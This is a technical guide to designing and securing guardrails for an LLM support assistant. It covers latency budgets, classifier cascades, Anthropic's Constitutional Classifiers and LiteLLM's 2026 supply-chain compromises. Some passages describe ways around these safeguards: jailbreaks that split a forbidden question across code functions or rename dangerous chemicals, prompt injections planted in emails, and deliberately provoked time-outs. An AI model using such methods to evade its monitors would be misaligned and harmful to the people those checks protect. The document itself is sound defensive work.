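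This is possible partly because the guard model writes only one token, for "allow" or "block". A language model reads its whole prompt in one pass but writes its answer one token at a time, so with a one-token answer, nearly all the work is reading. About 93% of what the model reads is instructions and policy text that stay the same every time. The server keeps the result of processing that part, a technique called prefix caching, and processes only the new message.

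The choice of model also helped reduce delay. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. In an earlier comparison, its median delay was 95 ms, while a model that uses all of its 8 billion parameters took 170 ms. The fastest candidate took 81 ms but blocked between a third and a half of harmless messages. Pal and colleagues also tried models hosted by outside companies, but the network and the hosts' own overhead kept them from meeting the limit consistently.

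The published times leave out a good deal:

- They cover the model call alone, without the network or the rest of the application.
- The system rejects prompts of more than 4,096 tokens before they reach the model. These made up 2.1% of production traffic.
- An exchange needs two calls, one for the message and one for the reply, and each has its own 100 ms.
- The slowest 1% of calls took longer than 100 ms once the load reached 30 requests a second.

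The median delay was 95 ms in the comparison of models but 19 to 25 ms in the load test, and the gap is unexplained. Pal and colleagues credit their new serving software with a reduction of about 30%, which is too little to account for it. Another team should not assume it will reach the load-test range until it has tested on its own hardware. The guardrail also doesn't check retrieved text or tool calls, so it would cover two of the ten flows on the furniture shop's map.

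### Running checks side by side

Checks that don't need each other's results can run at the same time, so the customer waits only for the slowest one. Three checks that take 30, 60 and 190 ms would take 280 ms in sequence but only 190 ms in parallel. Every message still gets every check, but the shop pays for some wasted work because the slower checks also run on messages that the fastest one would have blocked.

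Running the three checks in parallel doesn't eliminate occasional long delays. If their delays are independent, each check must finish within the limit about 96.5% of the time for all three to do so 90% of the time.

### Starting the model before the verdict

The application can also start the main model while the input check is still running, and hold back whatever the model produces until the verdict arrives. If the check takes *D* and the model needs *F* to produce its first token, the first token can go out after

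max(*D*, *F*) instead of *D* + *F*

Suppose Qwen3Guard takes 190 ms to check the input and the model takes 400 ms to produce its first token. The user waits 590 ms for that token if the two run in sequence, but 400 ms if they run at the same time and the output is held until the check finishes. With a 500 ms check, holding the output would add 100 ms to the model's own delay.

Nothing passes unchecked under this arrangement, as long as the application holds both text and tool calls until the verdict arrives. If a refund goes out after 150 ms, a verdict at 190 ms comes too late to stop it. The shop also has to switch off any tools that run on the provider's side, such as a built-in web search, because the application can't hold those calls.

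Pal and colleagues require a request to pass their checks before the agent starts work, so the checks can't run alongside the agent. This rule is right for an agent that takes actions as it works, but stricter than necessary for a step in which the model only writes text.

The shop pays for the partial answers it discards, but this costs little if it blocks one message in a hundred. Masking still has to finish before the model starts, and discarded answers, like withdrawn ones, have to stay out of the conversation history.

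### Sending the explanation later

A verdict takes a few tokens, while an explanation can take hundreds. Like SentGuard, Avinash and colleagues' model writes the verdict first. For text, the verdict arrives after a median of 65 ms, while the complete reply takes 653 ms. The explanation goes into the log when it is ready. The application still waits for the verdict in every case, as the rule requires.

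An explanation written after the verdict can't improve it, but some guard models are more accurate when they reason first. Reasoning first doesn't always help, though. Avinash and colleagues trained a guard model to reason before it answers, and it did slightly worse on prompt injections in text than a version that gives only the label.

Liu and colleagues' guard model, REALGUARD, reasons before it decides, but in sequences of internal numbers instead of words. Its largest version reached a verdict in 57 ms, compared with 792 ms for the GuardReasoner model of the same size, and scored slightly higher on average across three safety tasks. A separate small model can write an explanation from the text and the internal numbers, which takes another 245 ms. Auditors should be careful with this explanation, because it may be plausible without matching how REALGUARD reached its verdict.

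### Checking a sample afterwards

Checking only a sample of traffic after the fact adds no delay, but it breaks the rule that nothing passes unchecked. A 5% sample misses 19 out of 20 harmful replies, and the customer will have read the other one before it is checked.

Sampling is still a good way to measure the checks that run on everything, and the judge used for this can be slow and expensive. Pal and colleagues have a stronger model judge production traffic without telling it the guardrail's decision. People then review the cases where the two disagree and some where they agree. The shop could also check tone only on a sample, since an occasional curt reply does little damage.

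### What a cascade saves and loses

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and a costlier one only on what the cheap check finds suspicious. If the first stage takes *t*₁, the second takes *t*₂, and the first sends on a share *e* of the traffic, the average delay is

*t*₁ + *e* · *t*₂

A 25 ms check that sends 5% of messages to a 720 ms judge averages 25 + 0.05 × 720 = 61 ms. But if the stages always took these times, 95% of messages would wait 25 ms and the other 5% would wait 745 ms. The median and the 90th percentile would both be 25 ms, so a team that monitored only those would miss the slow messages.

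Detection also suffers, because the system stops an attack only if both stages flag it. Suppose the first stage passes on 97% of attacks and the judge catches 93.5% of those it receives. The cascade then catches 0.97 × 0.935, or 90.7%, of all attacks. The judge cannot catch the 3% that never reach it. But false alarms fall too, as in Wang and colleagues' two-stage check on streamed answers. The first stage can therefore be very sensitive, since a false alarm there adds some delay rather than causing a refusal.

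Broyde and Joshi simulated cascades on 1,000 synthetic clinical texts, half of which broke a policy. Their best encoder missed 9 of the 500 violations and the cloud judge missed 7, with none in common. A simple cascade missed all 16, because the encoder's nine misses never reached the judge and the judge overturned the encoder's correct flags on the other seven.

Two thresholds worked much better. The encoder passed texts with low scores, blocked those with high scores and sent only the uncertain ones to the judge. Depending on the thresholds, this cascade missed three to six violations, raised no false alarms and sent 1.9% to 6.2% of the texts to the judge. The results come from saved predictions on short texts with at most one violation each, so live traffic would probably produce more uncertain cases.

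Qwen3Guard's three labels already form such a scheme. The shop could pass messages the model labels safe, block those it labels unsafe and send "controversial" ones to a judge. In Waibl and colleagues' test, the model labelled 82.3% of harmful requests unsafe and another 12.6% controversial. If the judge caught 93.5% of the controversial ones, the model and judge together would catch about 94.1% of harmful requests, almost as many as strict mode. That estimate is probably optimistic, because borderline requests are harder to judge than average.

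A cascade is faster on average than running the second stage on everything only when *t*₁ is less than (1 − *e*) · *t*₂, where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the times the two stages take and *e* is the share of texts the first stage sends on. Chen built a cascade close to this limit. Its first stage took 38.9 ms and sent on 7 of 130 texts, for an average of 41.6 ms per text. The second stage took 21.8 ms, plus 28.8 ms to hand the text over. Sending every text through the same handover would have taken about 51 ms per text, so the cascade saved about 9 ms. Without the handover, the second stage alone would have been almost twice as fast as the cascade.

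Attackers can also drive up the cost of a cascade by sending obviously suspicious messages. With a single threshold, all of them go to the judge. A second threshold blocks the clearest cases locally, and rate limits cap the number of remaining messages.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks shows how much a cascade can reduce cost. The original system (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer as the model wrote it. Its developers wrote a "constitution" that sets out which content is harmful and which is allowed, and used it to generate training examples. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the system increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its practical use.

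Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also found two ways around that design. An attacker could split a forbidden question across a program's functions and ask the model to reassemble it, so that the prompt classifier had nothing to flag. Or the attacker could tell the model to call dangerous chemicals by harmless names, which the answer classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the prompt. Disguises like these make the model less capable, by widely varying amounts. Of two such disguises, one reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49%, and the other reduced it to 32.3%.

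The team first tried to fix this with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but needed 50% more computing than the two separate classifiers. The team then put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it, which screened everything and passed roughly 10% to the exchange classifier.

In the final version, a probe does the screening with almost no extra computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate small guard model. During training, they average the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm.

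The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines both scores:

*z* = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier)

The second stage therefore can't simply overturn the first, the way the judge did in Broyde and Joshi's simple cascade. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining two separate classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attack tests, because the probe's verdicts overlapped less with a classifier's than two classifiers' verdicts did with each other.

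To test each version, the team paid outsiders to attack it with eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing, relative to the older design | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts |
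|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. The only vulnerability they found took 30 hours, and no attack produced sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

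The reduction in computing is the strongest result. The headline comparison with 0.38% overstates the fall in refusals, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system refuses slightly more than the cascade without a probe. Its 0.050% refusal rate comes from a month of running in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, when it recorded verdicts without enforcing them.

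The security gain is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but about 12% of the time they would produce one or none by chance. The protected models and some of the questions and rewards also differed between tests. With great effort and automated tools, experts outside the reward programme found attacks against the two-classifier cascade that worked on all eight questions.

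The shop benefits if its model's provider runs such a probe. The shop can also copy the design by using a sensitive first stage that needs little computing and counting its score toward the final decision. The classifiers Cunningham and colleagues tested cover weapons, so the shop still needs its own checks for a planted refund instruction. They also measured computing, which doesn't translate directly into delay.

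### A budget for the support assistant

The shop receives 10,000 messages a day and wants its checks to add no more than about 100 ms to an ordinary reply. The budget assumes that the main model takes 400 ms to produce its first token and that each message brings in three short emails. It uses the times measured above, plus 36 ms for each check on a streamed sentence.

| Check | When it runs | Time | Delay the customer notices | Cost per 1,000 messages |
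|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, rate limit and format | First | Under 1 ms | Under 1 ms | Close to zero |
| Masking of the message and emails | Before the model starts | Up to 40 ms | Up to 40 ms | Close to zero on the shop's own server |
| Injection detector on the message and each email, side by side | Before the model starts | 30 ms | 30 ms | $0.08 |
| Guard model on the message | While the model starts, with output held | 190 ms | None | $0.13 |
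| Judge for the most suspicious 5% of messages | While output is held | 720 ms | About 510 ms, for those 5% | Under $0.01 |
| Check on each sentence of the reply | While the model writes the next one | 36 ms | 36 ms | $0.38 |
| Four refund rules | Before any payment | A few ms | A few ms | Close to zero |
| Groundedness check on the 2% of replies that mention a refund | After the whole reply, before display | 760 ms | 760 ms, plus the loss of streaming | Under $0.01 |
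| Stronger judge on 1% of replies | Afterwards | Over 1 s | None | $0.01 |

An ordinary message waits about 107 ms for its checks, compared with almost 300 ms without held output. The application has to fetch the emails before the guard model has cleared the message, which is acceptable here because the search only reads data and can reach only this customer's emails. The shop should also split long emails into passages, because the injection detector could use up the whole budget on one very long text.

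The checks cost about $6 a day in total if the shop pays only for the seconds it uses. Waibl and colleagues' figures imply a GPU rent of roughly $2.40 an hour, or about $58 for a full day, and these checks would keep the GPU busy for only about two and a half hours. A shop of this size should therefore look for a host that charges by the call, and add that host's network time to the table. A GPU of its own makes more sense with several times the traffic. At that volume, guard models also cost much less per message because they can process texts in batches. Batching cut Qwen3Guard's cost from $0.129 to $0.004 per 1,000 requests in Waibl and colleagues' tests.

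## When the guardrail fails or is compromised

A guardrail is software, so its server can crash, someone can steal its keys, and an administrator can change its settings. Under zero trust, no component is trusted just because it is part of the defence, so the furniture shop has to plan for a guardrail that returns no verdict or that an attacker controls.

### NIST's threats applied to guardrails

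Rose and colleagues describe seven threats to a zero-trust system itself. They wrote about corporate networks, but each threat has a counterpart in a guardrail.

| Threat | What it means for a guardrail |
|---|---|
| Subverted decisions | Someone with administrator access raises a threshold or adds an exemption, by mistake or on purpose, and attacks pass as ordinary traffic |
| Denial of service | A flood of messages makes the check time out, and if the application then lets traffic through, the attacker has switched the check off |
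| Stolen credentials | A stolen gateway key lets an outsider use the models, and a stolen administrator account lets them rewrite the policy |
| Blind spots | An encrypted connection goes straight to the model provider, or a photograph reaches a check that can process only text |
| Stored data | Logs collect customers' messages, and the policy file tells an attacker which patterns and thresholds to avoid |
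| Proprietary formats | The shop can't move its rules quickly when the vendor has an outage or a security problem |
| Automated administrators | An attacker tricks a model that is allowed to tune the policy into loosening it |

An outage can be partial. Rose and colleagues mention an attacker who blocks traffic from one branch office or a single employee. A guardrail might also time out only on long emails, which an overall success rate would hide. Rose and colleagues suggest running the decision components in several locations. Every copy then needs the same version of the policy, or an attacker can keep retrying until a message reaches a copy with old rules.

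Rose and colleagues call it an open issue how automated components should prove their identity, and warn that software may need only a simple key where a person would need a second factor. The shop's enforcement point should accept verdicts only from a guardrail that has authenticated itself, and only for the exact text it is about to release. The guardrail can return a hash of the text (a short fingerprint computed from it) with each verdict, so that an attacker can't reuse the "safe" verdict from a harmless message for a different one.

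### Failing open and failing closed

When a check returns no verdict, the application can let the traffic through (fail open) or stop it (fail closed). This choice comes up routinely because checks time out or return unreadable answers even without an attack. In the BELLS-O benchmark, one judge gave no readable verdict on almost a fifth of requests.

Suppose the server that runs the shop's guard model and injection detector stops responding on a Saturday morning, and a customer asks where their table is. Failing closed would turn away about 400 messages an hour, nearly all of them harmless. Failing open would send unchecked messages and emails to a model that can issue refunds. The shop can avoid both with a restricted mode, in which the application stops retrieving emails and stored summaries, removes the refund tool, and lets the model only choose from a list of prepared replies. Code fills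 in the chosen reply from the customer's own order, so an attacker asking the same question could learn only where their own table is.

Another customer asks for €80 back, and the injection detector times out on an old email. The payment should fail closed, but the conversation can continue. The application can tell the customer that the shop has received the request, run the check again when the server recovers, and pass the case to staff if there is still no verdict after an hour, though this delays an honest customer. If the refund software can't evaluate its own four rules, for example because its database is down, the shop should pay nothing, since no other component enforces the €100 limit.

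In the third case, a customer writes "I can't do this any more" under a complaint about a late delivery. A word list flags possible self-harm, but the guard model that should judge the message doesn't respond. If the application fails open, the model may reply with something dangerous. If it fails closed, a person who may be in crisis gets an error message. The application should instead show a prepared reply from the shop that says where to find help, and alert a member of staff. If the customer was only talking about the delivery, they will have seen a helpline number they didn't need.

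These choices can be written as a comparison of two errors. Stopping an unchecked item does less damage on average than releasing it when

*p* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *C*

where *p* is the probability that the item is harmful, *H* is the damage if it goes through, and *C* is the cost of stopping a harmless one. With the costs used earlier for reviewing refunds, the break-even point is again about one attack in 40. Attacks are normally much rarer than that, so the formula seems to favour paying.

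But the ordinary rate doesn't apply to time-outs, because an attacker can cause them. An attacker who discovers that very long emails slow the detector down can send more of them, and then most of the refunds without a verdict may be attacks. It is safer to assume that every item without a verdict is an attack. If the shop could tolerate the damage from those attacks, it can let the items through. Otherwise it should stop them, and where stopping them would also do serious damage, it needs a prepared response like the one for self-harm.

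A simpler check can also replace one that fails. For example, a small encoder on the application's own server could take over from the guard model for a few hours, with a stricter threshold to make up for its lower accuracy. The substitute must not depend on the same server, network connection or key as the check it replaces.

These settings don't help if the component that applies them is down. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, had such outages in 2026 without any attacker. In April, when a customer's database became unreachable, the gateway froze for 30 to 120 seconds while it tried to disconnect. The customer's infrastructure treated the freeze as a crash and killed the gateway, so a brief database fault became a full outage. In September, a model provider kept failing while another of the gateway's data stores was unreachable. The record of failed attempts roughly doubled in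 size with every retry, until one process used 61 gigabytes of memory.

Both faults appeared when something else had already broken, which is when a team relies most on its fallbacks. The application therefore needs its own time limit for each check and a cap on retries. The team should test this by switching off the guardrail in a trial environment, because a check that can't run may report a pass, as NeMo's earlier versions showed.

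### When guard and model share weaknesses

A check can also run normally and still be wrong. If the guard model comes from the same family as the main model, the two were probably trained on much of the same data, so a disguised attack that gets past the main model's training may also get past the guard. The provider may also update both at once. Buying the guard from another vendor only partly helps, because checks from different vendors miss some of the same attacks.

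A judge may also follow instructions in the text it is assessing. NIST describes similar trickery against automated administrators. The shop can limit the damage by giving the judge no tools or credentials and accepting only a fixed set of answers. Any other answer counts as a missing verdict.

Practitioners have started to treat the separation of model and guard as a design rule. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners from fields such as telecoms, defence, banking and government in March and April 2026. A senior architect in telecoms argued that AI-generated code and AI-generated guardrails need separate sources, just as developers shouldn't write the only tests for their own code. Otherwise, the architect said, "you test what you implemented and not what you should". Bosch and colleagues develop this into a principle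 they call generator-guardian separation, which says that different teams should build the two components, train them independently and keep them apart in the architecture.

Others had arrived at parts of the same idea. An educational technology practitioner has one language model check another's output. The lead of a national government's digital platform follows a rule called "zero trust LLM": the model never receives real personal data. Bosch and colleagues note that such containment is expensive because it requires duplicate models and separate data.

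The study is good evidence that experienced engineers think this way, but it did not measure whether separation catches more attacks. The telecoms architect was talking about generated code, which is a fairly different case from a guard model on a live chat. The study does not distinguish strongly between AI used to develop software and AI inside a product. The interviewees came mostly from large organisations in Northern and Eastern Europe and North America, and few worked in legal or compliance departments. Bosch and colleagues concede that the most articulate interviewees may have had too much influence on the results, and give the architect's principle as an example.

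In one interview, a practitioner in defence surveillance described an internal test in which a prompt injection made a system talk about puppies instead of ships. The only remedy was a complete reset, which also erased everything the system had learned. A guardrail that adapts to live traffic has the same problem, so the organisation should keep dated copies of the guardrail's models, rules and thresholds, and be able to restore any of them within minutes.

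### What a compromised gateway exposes

A gateway concentrates most of these risks because it holds the company's provider keys and the plaintext of every conversation. Sending all traffic through it closes many small gaps but creates a single target. Cornelißen (2026) observes in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the most valuable keys of a company's AI systems are stored in the gateway.

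Attackers compromised LiteLLM's releases twice in 2026. On March 24, they uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public index from which Python programs install packages. The official advisory, reproduced by Openwall (2026), traces this to an access token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner. According to Datadog Security Labs, the malware gathered cloud credentials, SSH keys (used to log in to servers), database passwords and the secrets of automated build systems. The packages were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's executives Dholakia and Jaff (2026), but may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations (Ofonagoro, 2026).

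LiteLLM then rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and stronger controls, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The October attack succeeded anyway. Jensen and Wang (2026), who work for LiteLLM, reconstruct it in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*:

1. On May 27, someone at the company committed a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. The team removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the key, but never did.
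2. On October 10, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The token belonged to the owner of the company's whole GitHub organisation, although the agents only needed to propose code changes.
3. With that token, the attacker collected more credentials, including those of two engineers with maintainer rights.
4. The attacker couldn't get approval for a change that would make the release system fetch a malicious package, so they used the owner's token to switch the restrictions off.
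5. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to speed up releases, so that any two engineers were enough. The attacker had tokens for two.

The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared on October 21 at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed it shortly before 13:00, blocked it on PyPI at 13:23 and removed the last Docker images (packaged copies of the gateway) by 14:20. The company's own release system had built and signed 1.107.0, so a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

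Cornelißen's list of what the malware collected includes cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers and the model providers' keys from the gateway's database. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) describes stolen cloud credentials, developer secrets and provider keys. Neither reports stolen conversations. But the malware also installed a backdoor, and whoever controls a gateway can read everything that passes through it.

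*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. One company can download a package many times, so this is not a count of victims. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach. This fits LLMjacking, a crime in which someone runs models on a victim's account and leaves the victim with the bill. By October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

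*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports on a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. The research also found that LiteLLM's feature for adding custom guardrails let a logged-in user run code with full control of the host running those guardrails.

### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest remedy is to give each guardrail less access. A guard model only needs to receive text and return a verdict, so it can run without internet access or credentials for the refund software and order database. A gateway has to reach the model providers, but the shop can block all its other connections. That would have stopped the October malware from sending stolen data directly to the attacker's domain, though EchoLeak showed that an approved service can sometimes relay data. The cost is mostly labour, because the team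 has to maintain a list of permitted connections and repair the assistant when a provider changes an address.

Separate credentials limit what an attacker can do with a stolen one. Each application can have its own provider key with a monthly spending limit, which also restricts LLMjacking. The gateway should never hold the key that issues refunds. Separate credentials do mean more keys to renew and revoke, and the October attack began with a key that a company knew it had to revoke but didn't. Short-lived credentials help because they expire even if somebody forgets to revoke them.

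Pinning means installing one exact version of a program until someone deliberately changes it. LiteLLM says its official Docker image escaped the March attack because it used pinned dependencies. But Cornelißen reports that in October several of the labels people use to request images, including "latest" and "main-stable", pointed to infected copies. Because an attacker can move a label, a pin should name the package's hash, which changes with its contents. Waiting a week before any upgrade would have avoided both attacks, since each malicious version was gone within hours.

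Waiting to upgrade also delays security fixes. A team that stayed on the last version before the March malware would have kept a flaw in how the gateway verifies keys, which LiteLLM fixed in version 1.83.7. LiteLLM now distributes its most urgent fixes through a private registry first, because attackers can learn from a public fix how to exploit the flaw. The team needs an exception for urgent fixes and a named person who decides when it applies. It should first run the new version on a machine that holds no real keys.

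Logs need limits as well. In March 2026, LiteLLM found that if a custom guardrail returned the whole request, the gateway logged it, including API keys in plaintext. Anyone with access to the company's monitoring system could read them. For most messages, the shop can record the verdict, the score, the version of the check and a hash of the text. It can keep the full text of flagged items for perhaps 30 days, with personal data masked and access limited to a few people. These limits leave less evidence for investigating an attack that the checks missed, and fewer real messages for the next acceptance test.

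Attested hardware is the most expensive remedy. A confidential virtual machine keeps its memory encrypted, so even the cloud company running the server can't read it. Before sending any text, the application can request an attestation, a report signed by the hardware that identifies the software loaded on the machine. The application can then use the report to verify that it is connected to the intended guardrail rather than a modified copy.

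Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, measured how much this slows agents when each has its own confidential machine. Each machine took about 18 seconds to start. Reading small blocks from storage was 28% slower than on an ordinary virtual machine, and writing them was 16% slower. In a simulation with 10,000 agents, the typical delay before an agent could run was 1.8 seconds, about twice as long as with ordinary containers, and the slowest 1% waited at least 38 seconds.

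Their system, Omega, reduces this overhead by placing many agents in one confidential machine. The agents and the language model run at the lowest of three privilege levels. The component that enforces the policy runs above them, so an agent can't alter it. This component also records each action in a log that reveals tampering. Omega measures the unchanging parts of the platform once and reuses the result, so a new attestation covers only what has changed. Bodea and colleagues report that Omega matches the performance of systems without this protection, and that messages between agents travel more than ten times as fast as between separate confidential machines.

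An 18-second start matters little for a single guardrail that runs for weeks, except when a replacement has to take over after a crash. Omega's limits matter more. It doesn't defend against denial of service, physical attacks, or attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. It assumes that a component behaves properly once it has passed attestation, but attestation only identifies the code and doesn't show that it is safe. If the shop had told its systems to accept whatever LiteLLM signed, attested hardware would have confirmed that they were running the October malware. Attestation makes sense for a hospital or a bank that doesn't want its cloud provider to read its prompts, but the shop would gain more from pinned versions and separate keys.

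### What to monitor

The shop should count missing verdicts separately from "safe" and "unsafe" ones, for each check and each language. A sudden rise across all traffic suggests a fault. A rise on one account, or only on retrieved emails, may mean that somebody is provoking time-outs. The shop should also record how long it spends in restricted mode, because it could stay there indefinitely without anyone noticing.

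A guardrail failure can raise or lower the block rate. In February 2026, a reload of LiteLLM's list of models left part of its access rules out of date, and the gateway refused every request to newly added Anthropic models for about three hours. Users report that kind of fault, but they are unlikely to report a check that has stopped blocking, so the shop also needs an alarm for drops in the block rate. If a check normally flags 30 of 10,000 messages a day and the flags are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about √30, or 5.5. A count below 14 or above 46 is then more than about three standard deviations from normal, and somebody should investigate.

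Drift is slower and may not show in the block rate, since a check can miss more attacks while flagging more harmless messages. Every hour, the shop can send a fixed set of known attacks and harmless texts through the live system, with marks that tell the refund software to ignore them but that must stay hidden from the checks. Because the texts never change, a changed verdict suggests that the guardrail has changed, although some judges' verdicts also vary randomly.

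The shop can find traffic that skipped a check by comparing records from different systems. If the model provider bills 10,400 calls for a day on which the guardrail logged 10,000 input verdicts, 400 calls bypassed the guardrail, perhaps from the nightly job that summarises emails. The bill is a good source because someone who controls the gateway can't edit it. The shop can also compare payments with the verdicts that should precede them. Rose and colleagues add that a company can learn a lot from encrypted traffic it can't read, because the addresses remain visible. Any machine other than the gateway that connects to a model provider is worth investigating.

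Finally, the shop should keep a short list of the people and programs that may change policy, including thresholds, exemptions, time limits and the choice between failing open and closed. The list should also include anyone who may write a custom guardrail, since that permission can amount to running code on the gateway. Rose and colleagues call for logging every configuration change. The log should be on a system that the gateway's administrators can't alter, and each change should alert somebody who didn't make it. LiteLLM's attacker had to switch off the restrictions on the release system before publishing anything, and an alert about that might have reached someone in time.
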